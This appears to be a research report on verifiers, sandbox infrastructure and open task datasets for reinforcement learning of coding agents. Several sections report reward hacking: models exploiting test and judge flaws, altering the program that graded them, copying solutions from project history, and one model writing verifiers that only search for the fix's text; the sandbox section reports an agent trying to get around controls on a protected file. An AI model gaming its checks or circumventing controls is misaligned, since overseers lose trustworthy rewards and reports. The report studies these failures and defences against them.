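Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured both error rates directly. According to VentureBeat, it found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests. Datacurve stands to gain from the comparison, but OpenAI's audit makes the SWE-Bench Pro figures plausible.

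Researchers can also estimate false positives by adding tests. Expanding the tests 80-fold on HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises, lowered models' scores by up to 19% to 29%, according to Gupta and Joshi. On MBPP, a similar set, extended tests rejected 15% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted. Inspection showed that only about half of the rejected solutions were wrong, so adding tests can increase false negatives as well as reduce false positives.

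That trade-off is worse when a model writes the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an AI system looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. When a language model wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 62% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. Reflection's routine check, which runs the tests on the reference solution, would catch this particular defect.

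### Model judges

A judge model can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, and it can grade work that nobody knows how to write a test for. But it tends to accept work it should reject. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on a standard mathematics benchmark in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

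The formulas above show what these error rates would mean for a task with a 2% success rate:

| Verifier | Rejects correct | Accepts wrong | J | Real share of rewards at 2% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based mathematics checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Model judge, same benchmark | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro tests | 24% | 8.5% | 0.68 | 15% |
| DeepSWE tests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.99 | 87% |

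These figures are rough, because error rates depend on whose answers the verifier is checking, but they vary widely. The two coding benchmarks differ by less than a factor of two in J, yet on the harder task, an answer rewarded by one is nearly six times as likely to be correct as an answer rewarded by the other.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judgments from nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

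### Experiments with deliberate random errors

Several research teams have deliberately corrupted rewards to test how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python exercises. For a random share of the groups of sampled solutions, they changed every pass to a failure and every failure to a pass. They then evaluated the trained model on 90 other exercises with correct tests.

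With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards. The loss was about 2 points at 30%, and the score fell substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the true effect at 20% could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training tolerates inverted groups because the correct ones outweigh them. An inverted group produces exactly the opposite of the correct update, so if 20% of groups are inverted and 80% are correct, 60% of the signal is left. Verifier errors on individual rollouts do more harm because they distort the comparison within the group. Inverting the results of 10% of rollouts lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it to 89.1%. Most of these comparisons are based on only a few runs.

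Other experiments found that incorrect rewards can do more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were inverted. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data and penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, so a slower learner had no chance to catch up. An outside actor with a fixed GPU budget would face a similar limit on training.

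There is also reason to distrust results from Qwen models in particular. Random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 points, nearly as much as the 29 points from correct rewards, but did little for models from other families. Researchers disagree about why, though one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so some of the apparent tolerance for verifier errors may come from the model rather than the training method.

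Real verifiers don't make mistakes at random, and if I had to choose, I would give that limitation more weight than the exact percentages.

A string-matching checker that rejects one correct format will reject it every time, and a test suite with a gap has the same gap in every rollout.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such systematic errors by building them into a perfect verifier. The tasks were sums of decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew which answers were correct. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and changed only the verifier's flaw.

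Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format, and after a delay they did about as well as models trained with a perfect verifier.

Systematic false positives were much worse. One flawed verifier accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 the models had learned to get close, and the verifier was accepting nearly all their wrong answers. In Rad and colleagues' terms, f had risen towards 1 and J had fallen towards 0, so the models had nothing left to learn from and their accuracy stopped improving.

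Other versions accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With a harmless opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word was one associated with programming. The model had started writing imitation code with invented results so that it could use the word, and it unlearned how to do the arithmetic.

These results depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour by chance, and on how much higher that behaviour scored than its other attempts. The initial error rate didn't predict any of them. The model never learned to favour a word that earned the reward only half the time.

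This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the verifier's reward without doing what the task was meant to require. It doesn't require any intent to cheat. If a rollout happens to exploit a flaw and the verifier accepts the result, the update makes the same behaviour more common in the next batch. A random error rate of 5% stays at 5%, but a flaw that the model can exploit may affect only 0.5% of rewards at first and end up determining almost all of them.

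Hard tasks make this more likely, because when a model rarely earns a reward by solving the problem, training reinforces little besides the shortcut. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could alter the program that graded them. Early attempts to alter it failed and the models went back to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where rewards for solving the problems were scarce. One model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

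Not every flaw has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, another study in the survey, a model trained for 800 steps on programming exercises with incomplete tests. The tests overstated its progress throughout, but the false positives didn't increase, and its accuracy on other problems hardly changed. A gap in a test suite is harmful mainly if the model can find a way to exploit it that works on many tasks.

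A stronger model is more likely to find a flaw in its verifier. Huang and colleagues used a small judge that accepted meaningless answers surprisingly often when they tested it directly, yet the model they were training never exploited this. They suspect the model was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, a verifier that has worked well for small academic models may fail when it is used to train a leading lab's model.

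Models can also learn to hack from examples. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's rollouts, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Outside actors often start from rollouts like these because copying a better model is cheaper than training from scratch.

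### What it takes to harden a verifier

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment. "It needs to be robust. That's the minimum," said a researcher at one of the newer labs. Difficulty and variety help only if a reward means that the model did the task. Otherwise, a harder task makes the model more likely to learn a shortcut, and every rollout on that task makes the model worse.

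Models can also take shortcuts that don't involve the tests. The interviewees mentioned models that searched for a published solution or looked at later versions of the repository. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. Hardening an environment therefore includes controlling what the model can read, change, and reach over the network.

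To make a verifier more accurate, a developer runs a capable model on the task many times, reads the rollouts that passed, fixes whatever let an incorrect one pass, and checks that correct solutions still pass. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". The developer has to repeat much of this work when the model improves.

Improving verifiers has helped where researchers have measured it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which hardening the graders for tool-using agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real successes. Errors also tend to be concentrated. In the study of incomplete tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives, and checking 16 solutions per task was enough to predict where they would be. In the audit of coding environments, an automated process repaired 9 of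 11 hackable tasks for $3.60 in total, which suggests that a good coding model can do some of this work.

Judges are harder to repair. In one experiment, researchers collected inputs that fooled their judges and trained the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs. But when the researchers searched again, they found new inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

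The type of judge also matters. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps the model being trained learned to submit a stray symbol or gibberish, which the judge accepted, and training collapsed. A different judge, which gave its verdict directly, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward for the whole run. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal this difference, so a judge needs to be tested against answers designed to fool it.

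With any verifier, a developer can catch reward hacking early by having a better, more expensive grader score a small sample of rollouts during training. If the ordinary reward keeps rising while the sample's score falls, the model has found a flaw in the verifier. This check limits the damage but doesn't prevent hacking, and it requires a grader that the model can't also fool.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had yet published a study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. Those tasks give a model many more ways to go wrong, so verifier error rates that are tolerable in arithmetic may be too high there.

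### What tests don't measure

A patch can pass every test and still duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions, or make the next change harder. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better design trade-offs, which the tests can't measure.

To estimate how often this happens, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for the maintainers' strictness. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

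Some of the rejected patches were poorly written, but others didn't fix the bug or broke something else, so they were ordinary false positives. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not respond to the reviewers' comments as a human contributor would. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so developers evidently have some way to train for it.

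The main tool for this is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. For the calendar bug, the criteria might be that the fix reuses the library's existing date functions and leaves unrelated code alone. Specific criteria like these are easier to judge consistently than "Is this good code?", and the developer can see where the model lost points.

However, rubrics add a new source of error, because the list of criteria can itself be wrong or incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, separates this problem from errors made by the judge. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented that growth, but judges who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred those of the untrained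 model on 78% of prompts. The model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what made an answer good.

Better rubrics reduce the problem. Models trained on rubrics written from a reference answer scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one. But writing rubrics this way requires an expert, or at least a good example, and automatic verification was supposed to remove that need.

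For software, the safest arrangement is probably Reflection's, in which the judge can only cancel rewards that the tests have granted. If the judge is too lenient, the only harm is that some bad patches keep their rewards, and a model that learns to exploit the judge still has to pass the tests. An outside actor with a strong model can use it as the judge too, paying only for the GPU time. But a judge with the same weights as the model it grades is likely to miss the same problems, and it can't enforce a design standard it hasn't learned.

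## What does it take to run thousands of sandboxes at once?

The coding run in the earlier example has 16 tasks per step and 64 rollouts per task, so each training step needs 16 × 64 = 1,024 sandboxes at once. If the trainer grades each patch in a second sandbox, as Amazon's does, it needs up to 1,024 more. Each step needs a new set, so the whole run uses about a million sandboxes, or two million with grading.

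### Why every rollout gets its own machine

A coding agent edits files, installs packages and starts servers, and its later commands depend on those changes. If two rollouts shared one copy of the calendar library from the earlier example, a fix made in one could make the other's tests pass, and comparing their scores would be meaningless. All 64 rollouts therefore have to start from identical copies and stay isolated from each other until the tests have run.

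Isolation also protects the host computer and everyone else's rollouts. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report damage that agents caused on DeepSeek's sandbox platform. One agent searched every file from the root directory down and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another filled tens of gigabytes of storage by running a command that prints the same line forever. A third corrupted the file system when it tried to get around the controls on a protected file by swapping the file's contents with another's.

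Ordinary containers start quickly, but they share the host's kernel, so a kernel crash caused by one can stop them all. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which isolates better but uses more memory. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks, microVMs for security tasks, and full virtual machines for systems such as Android. Reflection started with gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection later moved some sandboxes to microVMs because they behave more like ordinary Linux.

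The sandbox's settings can also change the score. Yan and colleagues ran the reference fixes for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different conditions, and 15 passed under some and failed under others. For 11 of the 15, blocking internet access was enough to change the result. An outsider who copies the tests but not the settings will therefore get a less accurate verifier.

### The life of a sandbox

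First, the host machine needs the task's image. DeepSeek's sampled images averaged between 4 and 12 gigabytes, depending on the programming language. On Amazon's system, a grading sandbox typically took 4 seconds to start if the image was already on the machine and 17 seconds if the machine had to download it. DeepSeek can't keep every image on every machine, because one week's work used more than 130 terabytes of images and task files.

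A rollout reads only about 4% to 13% of its sandbox's image, so DeepSeek fetches each part when the sandbox first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, this cut the time to finish all the tasks from over 60 minutes to about 35.

Next the machine starts the sandbox and gives it a network address. Requests come in bursts. When two of Amazon's runs started together, they generated 132 sandbox requests in one second, compared with an average of 1.8. In one test of 1,000 sandboxes, the default scheduler put as many as 65 on one machine, and 254 failed to get an address at the first attempt. When Yan and colleagues spread the sandboxes out, with at most three per machine, none failed, and 99% were ready within 8 seconds instead of 57.

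Once the agent starts working, its sandbox is mostly idle. In Amazon's sampled rollouts, a sandbox spent 74% to 91% of its lifetime waiting for the model to write its next command. Even so, a small delay on each command adds up. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an extra 10 milliseconds per command adds 417 hours of sandbox time over a million rollouts of 150 commands each.

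They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes. Their most striking figure is a 110-fold difference in start-up time between the fastest and slowest kinds of sandbox, but it comes from nearly empty workloads. With a real repository to download and test, the difference between the same two kinds was about 1.9-fold. Over 150 commands, the slowest kind took 19 seconds longer than the fastest, which is less than 3% of the median 12-minute rollout in Reflection's run.

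After the tests, the system has to delete the sandbox, which is hard to do reliably. If a trainer stops waiting for a slow request, the sandbox may still start and run unused. In one stress test, Amazon's system had at least 4,181 more sandboxes running than agents to use them. Abandoned sandboxes take up room that the next rollouts need.

### How long the GPUs wait

The trainer can't compare a group of rollouts until the slowest one has finished and its tests have run. Updating the weights while other rollouts continue offsets some of the delay, but the training GPUs still run out of finished groups. In three of Amazon's production campaigns, waiting for data took 65% to 78% of each training step.

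Sandboxes caused only a small part of this delay. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps to find which phase of which rollout had delayed the trainer. Starting the agents' sandboxes accounted for at most 0.9% of step time, and starting fresh sandboxes for grading accounted for 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11%, or 38% when each patch went through two test suites.

Independent test runs support the same conclusion. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained several large open models on coding tasks using rented sandboxes. Their training GPUs were idle between 30% and 74% of the time, mainly because the models were slow to generate text. Anyone with this problem needs more or better-organised GPUs for generation, and faster sandboxes would hardly help.

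When Chen and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous rollouts to 960, some sandboxes never started and others took an hour. They dropped to 96 rollouts, which used the GPUs poorly. The cause was a resource limit on their account with Modal, the company that rented them the sandboxes and supplied credits for the experiments. Once Modal raised the limit, large numbers of sandboxes ran stably. Finding the cause took help from Modal's engineers, which not every customer will get.

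### Prime Sandboxes

Prime Intellect ran into a different problem while training INTELLECT-3. Most sandbox systems use Kubernetes, an open-source program that manages containers across many machines. Normally, every command for a container passes through Kubernetes' central server, which checks it, logs it, and records it in a database that handles writes one at a time. This works well for an engineer who logs in occasionally, but commands from thousands of agents pile up in a queue.

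With thousands of sandboxes running, Senghaas and colleagues measured delays of up to 2.5 seconds on commands that should take milliseconds. Their software agents could take 200 turns. With one command per turn, each delayed by 2.5 seconds, a full-length rollout would have lost more than eight minutes.

Prime Intellect kept Kubernetes for managing the containers but stopped sending commands through it. A separate gateway looks up the sandbox's network address and sends the command there directly, and a small helper program beside the sandbox runs it. The helper also signals the trainer when the sandbox is ready, so the trainer doesn't have to check Kubernetes repeatedly. Sandboxes with custom images now start in under 10 seconds however busy the system is, and Prime Intellect keeps a pool of sandboxes already running for the most common images.

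The system aims to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine, which is possible because each sandbox reserves only a little processor time and borrows more when it runs something. At that density, the 1,024 sandboxes for one training step would need four machines.

During training, more than 4,000 sandboxes ran at once to test answers to short Python problems. For software engineering, Prime Intellect stored more than 20,000 images with repositories already installed. If a sandbox failed, the trainer excluded that rollout from the update, because scoring it 0 would have penalised the model for a hardware fault.

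The service still had problems in 2026. Chen and colleagues, who received hardware and advice from Prime Intellect, traced many of their failed runs to it. Some runs failed because leftover sandboxes had used up the account's quota. Others failed, often late, because the account had run out of credit.

### Anyrun

Cursor also started from another company's weights, the open model Kimi K2.5, but it built a much larger system. Its internal platform, Anyrun, gives each environment its own microVM, with room for a full set of development tools, a web browser and a graphical desktop. Cursor reports that each cluster can start more than 500 microVMs per second and manage hundreds of thousands. At that rate, a cluster could start the sandboxes for our 1,024-rollout step in about two seconds.

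Packing microVMs onto machines is difficult because each one needs far more processor time and memory while starting than it does later. A scheduler that counts only current use will overfill a machine, while one that reserves the peak for every microVM wastes most of the reserved capacity. Anyrun combines the usual scheduling rules with live measurements of each machine's load. Cursor spread the training run over several clusters and four regions, partly so that one failure couldn't stop it. The sandbox and text-generation services had outages, some of them total, but the training job survived.

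Anyrun can also save a *snapshot* of a microVM's disk and memory, or *fork* the microVM, which means starting a copy from its current state. After a crash, Cursor can restore a half-finished rollout without repeating hours of work. Forks would suit the method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, which tries different actions from the middle of a rollout.

Cursor could justify building all this because it also uses Anyrun to run the cloud agents it sells to customers. Few outside organizations could justify it for training alone.

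### Doing without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs rollouts without containers. Most Python projects need only the right version of Python and some libraries, so a container image with its own copy of an operating system is largely wasted. The system gives each rollout a private directory and uses standard Linux features to make that directory look like the whole file system. It then unpacks the project and a folder of libraries, typically about 100 megabytes, from a compressed archive.

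This reduced storage from 605 gigabytes to 89 for SWE-bench Verified, and from 295 gigabytes to 13.5 for SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 tasks. The SWE-smith saving may be overstated, because only about 20,000 of its tasks worked with the default installation commands and the researchers dropped the rest.

Average set-up time fell from 89 seconds to 24 in training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, and the trained models scored about the same as models trained with containers. But the advantage disappeared when one machine had to run too many sandboxes:

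| Sandboxes at once | Training machines | Set-up, containers | Set-up, MiniSandbox | Whole rollout, containers | Whole rollout, MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s | 350 s | 228 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s | 361 s | 236 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s | 431 s | 551 s |
| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s | 416 s | 259 s |

With 256 sandboxes on one machine, unpacking the archives and running the agents overloaded the disk and processors, and rollouts took longer than with containers. Adding a second machine solved this. The containers in this comparison were slow to start, with Amazon's taking 4 to 17 seconds, so someone with a well-run container service would save much less time but would still save storage.

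MiniSandbox gives up some isolation. Yuan and colleagues say it is less suitable for untrusted or malicious code, and a model in training can produce both, as DeepSeek's experience shows. It works only on Linux, can't handle tasks that change the kernel, and offers less control over the network.

It also made the verifier slightly more lenient. The researchers couldn't get some of the SWE-bench Verified tests to work, so they ignored those failures. Of one model's 500 patches, MiniSandbox accepted 7 that the official containers rejected. This may be a good tradeoff for a university group training a small model on Python bugs, but it is a poor one for anyone training a strong model that looks for ways around its tests.

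### What the machines cost

In a typical Amazon experiment, 16 GPUs supported 128 rollouts at once, or eight per GPU. Each rollout's sandbox reserved two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, so each GPU needed 16 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory for its sandboxes. Using list prices, Yan and colleagues estimated that the sandboxes for three production campaigns cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs.

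That figure excludes the cost of engineers. It also comes from a 35-billion-parameter model on expensive GPUs, and the share would be higher on cheaper GPUs. On the other hand, Amazon sets aside all the processor time and memory reserved for each sandbox, although a sample of sandboxes used only 10.5% of the reserved processor time and 1.9% of the memory. With 8 gigabytes of memory reserved for each, 21 sandboxes fit on one of Amazon's 96-processor machines, so 1,024 would need 49 machines. At Prime Intellect's target density, they would fit on four, although its sandboxes and machines may differ in size.

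DeepSeek packs sandboxes even more densely. One unit of its platform has nearly 160 machines with about 30,000 processor cores and runs about 380,000 sandboxes at peak, or roughly a dozen per core. Some of the overflow runs on rented cloud machines.

Keeping sandboxes ready in advance doesn't seem worth the extra processor time. When Amazon did this for grading, the wait for a sandbox fell from about 6 seconds to 0.1, but the sandboxes reserved about two and a half times as much processor time. Over three pairs of runs, Yan and colleagues couldn't show that training went faster once it was under way.

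The storage needed depends on whether tasks share images. SWE-Gym, a collection with a separate image for each of its 2,400 tasks, takes up 6 terabytes, according to Yuan and colleagues. That would fit on a few ordinary disks. SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks but takes up a twentieth of the space, because many of them share an image.

An actor can also rent sandboxes by the hour from companies such as E2B, Modal and Daytona. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that its model, whose developers aimed for low cost, relied on E2B's software, and that the system created more than 100,000 sandboxes during training and evaluation. Renting saves engineering work but subjects the actor to the provider's limits. Amazon's researchers began with their company's hosted sandbox service, which at the time offered a single sandbox size, no custom images and a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions.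 They stopped using it after rollouts began to time out.

### Whether this is a lasting barrier

Much of the necessary software is free. Kubernetes, gVisor and the main microVM programs are open source, as are several complete sandbox managers:

| System | Largest number at once | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's DSec | about 380,000 | DeepSeek only, but some storage components are open source |
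| Cursor's Anyrun | hundreds of thousands per cluster | Cursor only |
| Amazon's Sandman | 11,858 very small ones | Amazon has promised to release the main parts |
| Prime Sandboxes | over 4,000 | customers of the hosted service |
| agent-sandbox | 10,000 requested together in a test | anyone (open source) |
| SWE-MiniSandbox | 320 on two machines | anyone (open source) |

The best evidence on whether the free tools are good enough is a test by Yan and colleagues that matches our example. Using real software-engineering images on 40 machines, they requested 1,024 full-size sandboxes each from Amazon's Sandman and two open-source managers, agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox. All three systems delivered every sandbox within 36 seconds, and every command succeeded. Each system used only one image, so the test was easier than a real training step, but a step with 16 tasks needs only 16 images.

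When asked for 10,000 sandboxes, the free tool agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 with its default settings and left 2,570 running after the program that requested them had exited. It delivered all 10,000 after Yan and colleagues made it send requests more slowly and retry the ones that failed. OpenSandbox, also free, delivered about 5,600 even with slower requests. Amazon's team had spent more time tuning its own system than these two, so a specialist might get better results from either tool.

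The failures hardest to notice affect the rewards. An early version of Amazon's software could report a failed command as successful, and the records don't show how often it did. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside Amazon's sandboxes and could have changed the files the tests examined. Unlike a crash, which produces an error message, a wrong result goes into the weight update, and the developer may see only that the model improves more slowly than it should.

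Running thousands of sandboxes is an engineering task, not a lasting barrier for an actor with money and a few experienced cluster engineers. Prime Intellect and Cursor both managed it while building on other people's weights, and the machines cost a few percent of what the GPUs do. A small group can run about a thousand at a time by renting sandboxes or using the free tools, but will probably lose some runs while it learns. Running hundreds of thousands at once still requires a custom system like DeepSeek's or Cursor's, and few outside actors have enough GPUs for that many rollouts.

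## How many tasks are openly available, and how are they made?

By late 2026, anyone could download about 176,000 software-engineering tasks, each with an environment and an automatic verifier. Nearly all came from code on GitHub, which was turned into tasks mostly by AI models. The 1,000-step run in the earlier example needs about 64,000 candidate tasks, so the open supply is large enough for it. But most of the tasks are small Python repairs, people have checked few of them, and many are either faulty or too easy for a leading model. Mathematics problems, puzzles and text questions, such as those from RLVE and Golden Goose, are much more plentiful but less useful for training a programming agent.

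### From a merged change to a task

SWE-Gym, one of the first open training sets, has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. According to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), experts validated its tests. The release also includes 64,689 bug reports from 358 repositories, but these don't come with environments. Containers in which a project's tests would run were scarcer than bug reports.

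Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius automated this step in *SWE-rebench*. They began with about 450,000 pull requests (developers' proposals to change a project's code), each linked to an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or feature request. They kept the about 153,400 pull requests that a maintainer had merged, that resolved a single issue, and that changed both code and tests in no more than 15 files. Their software then split each one into a solution and a set of tests.

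Next, a language model tried to work out how to install each project. Tasks from the same version of a project shared one installation recipe, because dependencies rarely change within a version. The model read files such as the README, wrote up to three recipes, and used the error messages to correct those that failed. In 31% of the repositories, it found a working recipe for at least one task.

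The system then built a container and ran a before-and-after check like Reflection's. At least one of the pull request's tests had to fail without the known fix, and all of them had to pass with it. The system also recorded the exact version of every library so later releases wouldn't change the result.

This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or one for every 21 pull requests. The low yield does little harm, because software does the sorting and GitHub has millions more pull requests. But the filtering makes the tasks less varied, because those that remain come from projects that are easy to install and whose developers write tests.

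The before-and-after check shows only that the tests can distinguish the broken code from the fixed code. The issue may still leave out something the tests require. To flag such tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human reviews of an existing benchmark. The model was 67% accurate at predicting whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for a baseline that always gives the more common answer. It was 79% accurate at predicting whether the issue was clear, compared with 80% for that baseline. The dataset includes the model's labels, but they are too inaccurate to be used to remove bad tasks reliably.

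### How far mining can go

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the method to 20 languages and counted what was left after each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also has a link to an issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 |
| Environment works, and a test fails before the fix and passes after it | 41,349 |
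| Judge models find the issue clear enough | 33,049 |
| Gives the same result in three runs | 32,079 |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Most of the others dropped out before anyone tried to install anything, because they lacked tests or a linked issue. The team recovered some of those without a linked issue by having a model write the task description. That added more than 120,000 tasks, which come with installation instructions but no ready-made containers. They are also less reliable. In a check of 509 model-written descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, and 2.4% revealed the solution itself.

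More attempts would have prevented many of the failed installations. The team allowed one attempt per repository, and about 20% succeeded. In a trial on 103 tasks, one of its agents succeeded on 27% with one attempt per task and on 63% with ten. The yield therefore depends partly on how much a developer spends.

Model calls for the installations cost about $1,900 in total, but building the containers took about 26,400 machine-hours, or 50 minutes per finished task. *MEnvAgent* (2026) also identifies container building as the main bottleneck. An ordinary Docker setup could handle only 10 to 15 builds at a time, so the MEnvAgent team moved the builds to a Kubernetes cluster.

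*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough and much more expensive process, which produced OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks from 12,800 repositories. For each pull request, one AI agent explored the repository, another wrote the container's build instructions, a third wrote the test script, and a fourth examined the results and sent corrections back. This took about two weeks on 64 machines and cost $891,000, or about $20 per task. At an assumed $1 per machine-hour, SWE-rebench V2 would have cost less than $1 per task. Much of the difference is probably because SWE-rebench V2 works out the installation once per repository and reuses it.

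*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest collection of this kind, with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. The team at Alibaba trained a model to build the environments. The model could switch a repository between its broken and fixed states, test its own verifier on both, and try again if the verifier failed. On a sample of pull requests, repeated attempts raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

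Some builders cheated too, by writing verifiers that searched the source code for the text of the known fix and never ran the program. Such a verifier passes the before-and-after check, but it would reject a correct fix that was written differently and accept a broken one that contained the expected text. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, about one in twelve of its apparent successes had this kind of verifier. To prevent this, Alibaba also uses the model it trained to inspect each verifier during the build. If the inspection finds cheating, the builder has to try again.

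Using tests written by models instead of developers can also increase the yield. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, had one model write tests and another write the task description after reading those tests. The description can then mention any function name the tests require, which avoids a common fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Their dataset, Scale-SWE, has 100,000 Python tasks from 5,200 repositories.

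### Planting bugs in working code

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reverses the process by getting the current code running and then breaking it, rather than finding a bug and then trying to make the old code run. This method produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories.

In the calendar example, the software would start from the repaired library and remove the rule about years divisible by 400. The existing test for 29 February 2000 would then fail. A language model would read the planted bug, the test and the error message, and write a bug report like one a user might submit. The repaired library would be the reference solution.

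SWE-smith makes bugs in several ways. It can prompt a model to insert one, or to rewrite a function from only its name and description, which may introduce a mistake. A simple program can also delete a condition or change an operator. Other tasks undo an old pull request or combine several bugs. SWE-smith keeps only the bugs that make at least one passing test fail, which about half of the candidates do.

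The whole set cost $1,360, or 2.7 cents per task, and took one researcher about 20 hours. That price includes bug reports for only about 10,000 tasks. Writing the rest at the same rate would raise the cost to about 5 cents per task, still hundreds of times less than OpenSWE's.

The method still needs repositories with good tests. For *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) started with more than 1,000 repositories and found only 77 that they could build and whose tests they could run. They then mapped which functions each test exercised and planted bugs only in those functions. In a comparison on 25 repositories, this raised the share of usable bugs from 35% to 51%.

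Planted bugs also tend to be small and artificial. The median SWE-smith bug changes five lines. To make more natural bugs, *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model, on a single GPU, to turn correct code into faulty code. Engineers compared the model's bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and judged the synthetic bug more likely to occur in practice 56% of the time, or 61% for a variant that first describes the bug in words.

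Baidu's *SWE-Hub* (2026) uses one environment for several kinds of task. An agent first packages a repository in a container with a standard command for running its tests. One generator then plants small bugs in many programming languages, while another plants bugs that involve several modules and writes reports that describe only the symptoms. A third removes large parts of the code, which the model must rebuild from written requirements. Because all three generators share this setup, Baidu can add a new kind of task without repeating the installation work.

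### Whole programs and terminal work

Most mined and planted tasks require the model to repair existing code. In *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the model must instead recreate an entire program. It gets the user documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not read. Without the original source code or network access, it must write new code that behaves the same way.

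To build such an environment, an AI agent writes one script that downloads everything the project needs and another that compiles the project offline. Other agents write tests for different parts of the program, guided by measurements of which code the tests haven't reached. The system discards tests that the original program fails, tests whose results change between runs, and tests that a dummy program passes. It also flags tests that check too little. This process produced 1,648 environments in C, C++, Go and Rust from 30,459 candidate repositories.

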